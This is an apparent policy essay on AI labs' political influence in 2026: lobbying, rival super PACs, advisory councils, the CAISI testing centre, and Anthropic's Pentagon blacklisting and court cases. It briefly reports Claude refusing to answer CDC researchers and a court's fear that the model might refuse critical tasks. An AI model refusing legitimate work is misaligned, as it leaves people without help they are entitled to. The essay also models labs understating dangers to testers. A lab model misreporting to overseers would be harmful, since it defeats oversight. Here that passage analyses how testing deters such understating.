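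A few million dollars of lobbying did not protect Anthropic from officials who were set against it. This does not show that the lobbying did nothing or made matters worse. Anthropic's lobbyists may have helped to end the suspension within three weeks. Companies hire lobbyists because they are in trouble, so high spending can accompany bad outcomes without causing them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate after the June directive. OpenAI also set a spending record that quarter, when the government was delaying its latest model.

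Nvidia, which makes chips and doesn't train leading models, got much more from the government with a similar lobbying budget. It raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, the year it won permission to sell the H200 chip to China. Meta spent five times as much as Nvidia. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's personal closeness to Trump probably mattered more than that budget, and it involved no spending that a company has to disclose.

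Meta's case suggests that a company can have powerful allies without a good reputation. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Google's, Sundar Pichai, from a July 2026 Senate hearing on child safety. Juries had found both companies negligent a few months earlier. Issue One thinks the companies bought this protection. That may be right, but an administration that wanted American technology companies to prosper might have protected them anyway.

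State AI laws are a better comparison because much the same companies wanted much the same thing from two branches of government. In July 2025 they lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which had Sacks organise a task force to challenge them in court. Issue One lists the order among the industry's biggest wins and attributes it to lobbying. But the lobbying had failed in Congress, and Trump had been calling for a single national standard since the summer. What officials already wanted can explain why the companies won with one branch and lost with the other, but the companies' budgets can't.

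This agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that resources were a weak predictor of which side won. Money and contacts can apparently substitute for a safety reputation when officials want the same outcome as the company and don't much care about its safety record. There is less evidence that money and contacts can persuade officials who want something else.

### Leading the Future and Public First

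The labs' allies spent far more on the 2026 elections than the labs spent on lobbying. Two opposing networks of political committees led this spending.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants a single set of light federal rules in place of state AI laws. It has a committee for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a non-profit arm (Build American AI), which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the design to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. The plan is to raise a very large fund, punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and support allies in both parties.

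Its rival, Public First Action, usually called Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million in 2025, by its own account | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
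| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The amount Public First raised comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

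OpenAI and Anthropic play different roles in the contest, though it is often described as one company against the other. Brockman and his wife gave their own money to Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave company money to Public First, about $40 million of the group's $80 million. That is seven times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, so most of its political spending does not appear in its lobbying filings.

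Anthropic's donation gives officials weaker evidence of its concern about AI risk than the sales it gave up when it withheld Mythos. The donation is large for politics, but it is about 0.06% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Bloomberg reported for the company. A self-interested lab could easily justify spending that much if it expected the resulting rules to help it.

### The Bores race and the November results

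The largest contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June.

On these figures, Bores's side had nearly twice as much money as the side opposing him, although *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his defeat to Big Tech's money. The attacks may still have caused his defeat, since an advertisement that damages a candidate can have more effect than one that praises him. He might also have lost if neither group had spent anything.

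Leading the Future may have cared less about one seat than about deterring other lawmakers from supporting AI safety rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that it wanted to "intimidate" them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But the victory also mobilised donors who favour regulation. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

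Both networks largely withdrew for the general election. An analysis by *The Intercept*, published days before the vote and cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money spent there did more to raise a candidate's profile and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

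The biggest exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting her, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Leading the Future still had the higher win rate overall, with 85% of its candidates winning against 59% of Public First's, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without help. About 39 of them would be expected to win anyway, so the network's spending could explain only about two of its 41 victories. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost.

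Public First's record is also hard to interpret. The winning candidates it supported include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, but several of its Republicans lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. A committee that backed more Democrats would have won more races regardless of its spending. Guardrails Alliance, a third, smaller group, spent over $1 million each against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican. Both lost, though the Democrat's challenger was also a Democrat.

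Some other donors spent far more than the AI networks. Musk put more than $445 million into the election, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. His poor results suggest that even very large sums can't reliably decide elections.

Meanwhile, public opinion was moving against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The second figure may be inflated, because people asked directly about an issue tend to say it matters, and voters had not ranked AI high in earlier polls. But members of Congress have seen these figures, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that they would now fear voters more than the industry's spending.

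### Why access can rise without votes changing

Donors who help elect someone can expect that person to return their calls, but they are much less certain to get that person's vote.

Leading the Future's support has not stopped politicians from backing AI regulation. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that the group announced its support for Jay Obernolte in May. Two months later, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would impose binding safety duties on the largest labs.

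Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's new version, which would leave stricter state laws in place. His position suits Leading the Future, but that doesn't show that the network's money changed his mind. The network said it was backing "proven legislative champions" on AI, so it presumably chose him because it already liked his views.

Money can be enough to get a meeting with a member of Congress but far too little to change the member's vote. A meeting takes half an hour and few voters ever hear of it, while a vote is public and an opponent can use it in the next campaign.

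Most members also have a settled position before any lobbyist arrives. Suppose a donor's money gets its lobbyists a meeting with each of the 100 senators about a bill. If 45 senators firmly support the bill and 45 firmly oppose it, only ten are open to persuasion. If a meeting wins over one in five of those, the donor has gained 100 meetings and two votes. If the other side gets the same meetings, the donor may gain no votes at all. (These numbers are invented too.)

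Two senators' votes can still decide whether an AI bill passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes in favor. A group that wants no new law only has to keep 41 senators on its side, or persuade a committee chair not to schedule the bill.

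Votes are therefore a poor measure of the effect of access. A lobbyist may get a penalty reduced or a definition narrowed before anyone votes, or keep the bill from reaching the floor. The same contacts are more useful to a lab that wants to stop regulation than to one that wants it passed, so Anthropic would probably need to spend more than its opponents to have the same chance of success.

### Influence through other people's voices

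Officials discount what a lab says in its own interest, but they may not discount the same message from a charity or think tank. This gives a lab a reason to pay someone else to deliver it.

In the earlier worked example, a recommendation raised the official's belief from 0.5 to 0.82 if the official fully trusted the adviser, and left it at 0.5 if the official knew the adviser would back the measure regardless. If a group secretly repeats what its donor wants, the donor gets the full increase to 0.82, because the official trusts the group and doesn't know about the arrangement.

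Mouthpieces also make honest groups less persuasive. If the official suspects that one group in four is a mouthpiece but can't tell which, a recommendation from any of them raises the official's belief only to 0.71.

Donors look for groups that already share their views, so a group's agreement with its donor doesn't prove that the donor bought its opinion. The grant may only let the group hire more staff and write to officials more often. It is more suspicious if a group changes its position soon after a grant, or begins to comment on a subject that matters to the donor but has little to do with the group's own purpose.

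Both sides in the AI dispute accuse each other of something like this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is wrong about the two main AI networks, since Public First spent more than Leading the Future. It is closer to the truth if we count everything technology donors gave. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the elections, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million, according to Miller and colleagues. But those donors have interests besides AI, and a gift to a party doesn't show which policy the donor wants in return.

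Critics can argue that Public First, which gets half its money from Anthropic, is in effect a lobbying arm of the company. HR NEWS also says that the side calling for tougher rules has a transparency problem of its own. Public First did show some evidence of independence when it spent $15 million backing Bores, who had disagreed in public with Anthropic's Jack Clark over the RAISE Act. But electing someone who wrote an AI safety law would still have helped Anthropic's general cause.

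The wider charge that safety groups speak for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Encode's and LawAI's criticism of the company's leaked bill. That criticism doesn't settle the matter for every safety group, though, and donors can also have less visible influence, for instance on which subjects a group avoids.

An official can check for such disagreements only if the donors are public. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so an official who sees one of its advertisements can't tell whose views to compare it with.

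## Advisory seats, testing agreements and former officials

Members of an advisory body have regular scheduled meetings with officials, while lobbyists have to request each one. Members can raise a subject before officials have drafted anything on it, and officials can compare what a member told them earlier with what has happened since. Labs have similar lasting contact with government through agreements that let officials test their models and through employees who used to be officials, though these roles seldom give a lab the power to make decisions.

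Members who help set an advisory body's agenda can still have a lot of influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials act on 20% of the proposals the body studies and 2% of those it doesn't. A member who gets a proposal studied then raises the chance that officials act on it by 18 percentage points, without voting on it. The real effect would be smaller if officials mostly ask for studies of ideas they already like.

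### What the Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 because it worried that advisory committees had multiplied and that many worked out of public view. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains that the law generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Such a committee may only advise, and federal officials must make the final decision. Its members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

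The committee must also file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public and let people inspect its records. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that the committee can close a meeting on grounds that the Government in the Sunshine Act allows. A federal employee must normally call each meeting and approve its agenda, which limits how far members can steer the committee on their own.

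The balance rule is weaker for committees that a president creates by executive order. An agency that creates a committee on its own authority has to submit a plan for choosing members from the different groups affected, but a president doesn't, so the only check comes when the White House drafts the order.

A lot of advice falls outside the Act. It doesn't apply to groups made up only of federal employees, to groups the government doesn't manage, or to gatherings where people advise officials individually. A president can therefore invite five chief executives to lunch and ask each for an opinion, with no charter, notice or minutes. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee are also exempt, as are meetings to gather information or draft papers, so the public may not hear of a piece of advice until the full committee is ready to approve it.

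Conflict-of-interest rules depend on the type of member. Special government employees work for the government for a limited number of days and should use their own best judgement on its behalf, so they have to disclose their finances. Representatives speak for a company or another group, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest because officials expect them to be partial.

### The Homeland Security board

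In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) announced a new body to advise the secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The secretary exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". The secretary could appoint up to 35 members, all of them representatives, and remove them at will.

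The board's members included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Federal News Network. Digital Watch's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft CEOs appointed to new federal AI advisory board* also lists Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Other members included the chief executive of Delta Air Lines, the mayor of Seattle, and civil society figures such as Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

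Anthropic was much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so it is unlikely to have earned an advisory seat by size alone. Its safety reputation may have helped, but so may the fact that it was training some of the most capable models. That reputation didn't get Amodei a better seat than Altman's.

The seats probably did little for the labs' own policy requests. The board dealt mainly with how operators of essential services use AI, rather than with chip exports or rules for the labs' models. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* reported plans to meet in early May and then quarterly, so the board had time for only about three meetings before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

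That order had called for the board. Rescinding it did not by itself abolish the board, because the secretary had also relied on a separate power under the Homeland Security Act. But a secretary who answered to Trump could now remove the members at will.

### The president's science council

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025 and named its first 13 members in March 2026. According to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), its co-chairs are David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office.

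| | Homeland Security board, 2024 | President's science council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 35 | Up to 24, with 13 filled at first |
| Chair | The secretary of homeland security | Sacks and Kratsios |
| Members from AI developers | Include Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Pichai (Google) and Nadella (Microsoft) | Sergey Brin (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Members from Nvidia and AMD | Jensen Huang and Lisa Su | Jensen Huang and Lisa Su |
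| Other members | Include an airline executive, a mayor and civil society leaders | Investors, other technology and energy executives, and one university physicist |

The American Institute of Physics described the membership of Trump's science council as a striking departure from the councils of Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Under Biden, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific bodies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* found only one university researcher on Trump's council. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the administration has also dismissed hundreds of experts who volunteered as advisers elsewhere in government.

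Safety reputation does not explain whom Trump chose for his tech advisory council. Meta got a much lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's then-latest safety index, yet Zuckerberg got a seat and Altman and Amodei did not. Trump didn't consistently favour labs with poor grades, either. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, notes that he also left out Elon Musk, whose xAI had the same grade as Meta.

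A company's size explains a little more. Google, Nvidia and AMD had people on both bodies, presumably because any administration wants to hear from them. AMD's Su had also served on Biden's science council, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. But Microsoft got no seat in the first round, while the head of Oklo, a far smaller nuclear energy company, got one.

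Political and personal closeness fits the list better. David Friedberg, an investor, hosts a podcast with Sacks. Marc Andreessen is a main donor to Leading the Future. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, though this is weak evidence because any company that rich could afford it.

Biden's appointments also reflected what he wanted advice on. Deborah Stine, who worked with Obama's council, said that these bodies typically reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them. An administration will want to appoint civil society groups if it is concerned about AI's effects on the public, or people who can supply electricity for data centres if it wants more of them built. Policy fit therefore also partly determines who is appointed, before the members give any advice.

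OpenAI has some allies on the council. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) notes that Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and that Oracle, which has two seats, has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion. Oracle and Andreessen have good reason to favour data centres and fast growth, but less reason to relay OpenAI's views about testing. Anthropic would be unwise to count on either.

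### Sacks and the risk study

In October 2026, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force decided to commission a report from the council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", topics of direct interest to the labs. The force, named with Trump's preferred term for AI, is a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

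Sacks no longer held his White House post, but leading the study gave him a strong position from which to influence policy, because a study's leader can decide which dangers to cover and which experts to hear. Anthropic can submit evidence, but Sacks has already dismissed some of its warnings as self-serving.

Officials had narrowed the range of likely answers before the study began. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the task force would leave the industry to manage most of the risks. If the council recommends voluntary measures and the White House adopts them, that will be poor evidence that Sacks changed anything. A recommendation for compulsory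 testing would be much more informative, since neither Sacks nor Trump has wanted it.

The public may also learn little about how the advice was developed. The council can draft its advice in a subcommittee. FACA does not cover groups whose members are all federal employees, so whether it covers the task force could depend on whether the two outside participants, Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, count as members.

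### How testing can replace trust

Advisory bodies mostly hear what labs choose to tell them. Testing agreements, which are voluntary, give the government access to a lab's model, often before release, so that officials can look for dangerous abilities themselves. The Commerce Department's CAISI is the main civilian body for this work.

Government tests can make a lab more honest even if they miss many false reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would gain $50 million by understating a danger if nobody noticed, and lose $200 million if testers exposed it. Understating the danger pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%, so testers who would catch one false report in four would deter it. Officials then have a reason to believe the lab's report regardless of the lab's character.

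Government testing helps a lab with a poor safety reputation most. Officials who wouldn't take xAI's word that a model is harmless might accept the same finding from government scientists. Anthropic loses some of its advantage where tests can provide the evidence, though it gains a way to prove that an alarming claim is true. Its reputation is still useful on questions testers can't answer, such as how dangerous next year's models will be.

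The government needs more than a model's final answers, particularly when it tests agents. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. The AP also reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

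Testers also need money and skilled staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If its scientists have to ask a lab how to run the tests or interpret the results, they still have to trust the lab to some extent.

### How CAISI changed from 2024 to 2026

CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, responsible for evaluating models for national security risks, according to *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024). Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The other new leaders came from universities and government.

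In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its emphasis. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test for abilities that threaten national security, and assess foreign AI systems. Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited" by the old standards.

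Companies kept their access through this change, while other groups lost some of theirs. CAISI was now meant to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government. Oduro (2025), of the research institute Data & Society, contrasted this in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* with the earlier mission, which also included working with universities and civil society. But Oduro thought the problem had started under Biden. At a 2023 workshop before the AI Safety Institute's launch, officials had proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security.

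In May 2026, CAISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished the June executive order on reviewing new models. After Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally.

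Secrecy weakens the deterrent in the earlier example. If only a few officials learn that a lab understated a danger, the lab may lose $50 million instead of $200 million. Understating the danger would then be profitable unless the chance of exposure were at least 50%. Members of Congress also lose a source for checking what labs tell them. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Some results may still be worth keeping secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into software could help attackers.

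In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information). The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought the move might bring the centre more money and attention.

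OpenAI had argued for a different outcome. In June it asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing. The request may have served OpenAI's own interests, because the likely alternative was review by security agencies, which might delay releases for longer. OpenAI may also have preferred testers it knew. Five months later the centre was still not publishing, so OpenAI's standing and its long relationship with the centre had not been enough to restore the centre's public role.

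Sacks was also unhappy with the direction of policy because he thought overzealous testing could slow innovation, whichever agency ran it. Other White House AI advisers gave the same warning.

### People who change sides

A former official can bring a lab friends inside an agency and knowledge of how it works. The knowledge stays more useful than the friendships after a change of government, because the friends often leave too.

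Anthropic hired several prominent Biden administration officials. Elizabeth Kelly had directed the AI Safety Institute, Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan had advised Biden on AI. They knew how the government tests models and weighs security risks, which is useful to a company that has to explain its models to officials. Kelly's move also raises the common concern that an official who hopes for a job at a lab might go easy on it, though the hire doesn't show that she did.

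Albergotti reported in May 2025 that Trump officials had complained about these hires. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Sacks saw the hires and Amodei's decision to attend the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration as evidence that Anthropic would not support Trump's agenda.

The hires were weaker evidence of partisanship than Sacks seems to have thought. Most of the experienced AI officials who had just left government in early 2025 had worked for Biden, so a company with no party loyalty might well have hired them. Suppose a neutral lab had a 60% chance of making such hires and a partisan one an 80% chance. An official who initially saw a 50% chance that Anthropic was partisan should then have raised that estimate only to 57%. Someone already suspicious for other reasons could still have treated the hires as confirmation.

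A move from a lab into government caused trouble too. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the head of CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with the company. The government lost a director with inside knowledge of how a frontier lab works, which an inspector needs. A tie to a lab can bias an inspector, but the administration had accepted other industry ties when it put two technology investors, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of its AI policy.

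Tom Brown, rather than any of the three former Biden officials, led Anthropic's negotiations that summer over the controls on its models. The former officials' contacts may become more useful once Democrats control Congress, although all three had worked in the executive branch.

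## When a safety reputation counts against a lab

A lab's advice can have negative weight with an official who thinks the lab opposes the administration, because the official may take its recommendation as a warning. In the earlier worked example, a recommendation from a completely distrusted lab left the official's belief at 0.5. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the official expects the lab to recommend 30% of the measures that would help the administration and 60% of those that would hurt it. If the lab then recommends a measure, the official's belief that it would help falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so the lab would do better to say nothing.

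Anthropic's record has earned it trust from some audiences and this kind of hostility from others. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials defended the limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon could blacklist companies over any safeguard it disliked. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also backed the company.

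*Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice*, an opinion piece in PJ Media, presents Anthropic as a political opponent. It cites the company's former Biden officials, its support for candidates critical of Trump, and Amodei's comparison of chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". It also repeats Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI to argue for keeping the company blacklisted (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

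If an official already regards AI safety as a partisan cause, a lab won't win them over by being more cautious, because each new warning or refusal will look like further evidence of partisanship.

### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about limits that the department had accepted for two years. The fullest account, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relies mostly on undisputed facts.

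Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

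In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the demand applied to other companies too.

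Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He also argued his case in public during those months, including in a January essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

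On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

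### The blacklisting and OpenAI's deal

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under a power Congress created in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage and spying. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

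OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater". He also wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it supported AI regulation and did not support Trump. As Anthropic's chief executive, he was not a neutral judge, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

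OpenAI's deal suggests the Pentagon would work with a lab that had a fairly good safety reputation, if the lab accepted the department's terms. Experts grading labs for the Future of Life Institute had put OpenAI close behind Anthropic.

### Two courts, two explanations

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
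|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| What led to the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

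In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two prohibitions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth raised the idea only after the dispute became public. The government also gave up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model the Pentagon was already using.

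In April the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that the designation had no connection to Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It also held that a supplier could be a risk under this law without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

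The courts' legal conclusions are compatible because they concern different laws, but their explanations of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Most likely, both Anthropic's refusal and the publicity mattered. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being blacklisted, which suggests that advocacy alone was not enough to provoke the government. But if the government had objected only to a contract term, it could have bought from another company without also ordering the housing finance agency to stop using Claude. Michael's memo gives both reasons, first the contract terms and then the hostile publicity.

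In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

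Anthropic won in California but still lost its Pentagon business. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and the other designation stayed in force. The BBC reported that by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon mainly argues that Congress and elected leaders decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer could have to wait for the company's permission during an operation.

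In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The appeals judges also worried about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task when lives depended on it, and pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

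Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product and had never objected to a particular military operation. This is a good argument against autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer knows more than its customers about where its product fails, but it is less convincing on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but he also thought the law was out of date. Updating the law is a matter for Congress, and a supplier that tries to do it by contract is open to Thayer's objection. The Pentagon's argument, however, only justifies choosing another supplier, not punishing companies that buy Claude for unrelated work.

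By refusing, Anthropic also gave officials unusually good evidence of its sincerity. It risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and it later estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. This evidence can make Anthropic's advice more believable, but it can also make the company less attractive as a military supplier, because a lab that means what it says about AI risk is more likely to refuse an order than one that says it only for show.

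### Did the dispute make officials ignore Anthropic's advice?

The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract terms doesn't show that the Commerce Department or the White House would reject its advice about testing. A contract term limits one buyer, who can avoid it by going to another seller, while a policy recommendation proposes a rule for everyone, which officials can freely ignore. The two were hard to separate in this case because Amodei was also publicly recommending the limits he wanted in the contract as general policy.

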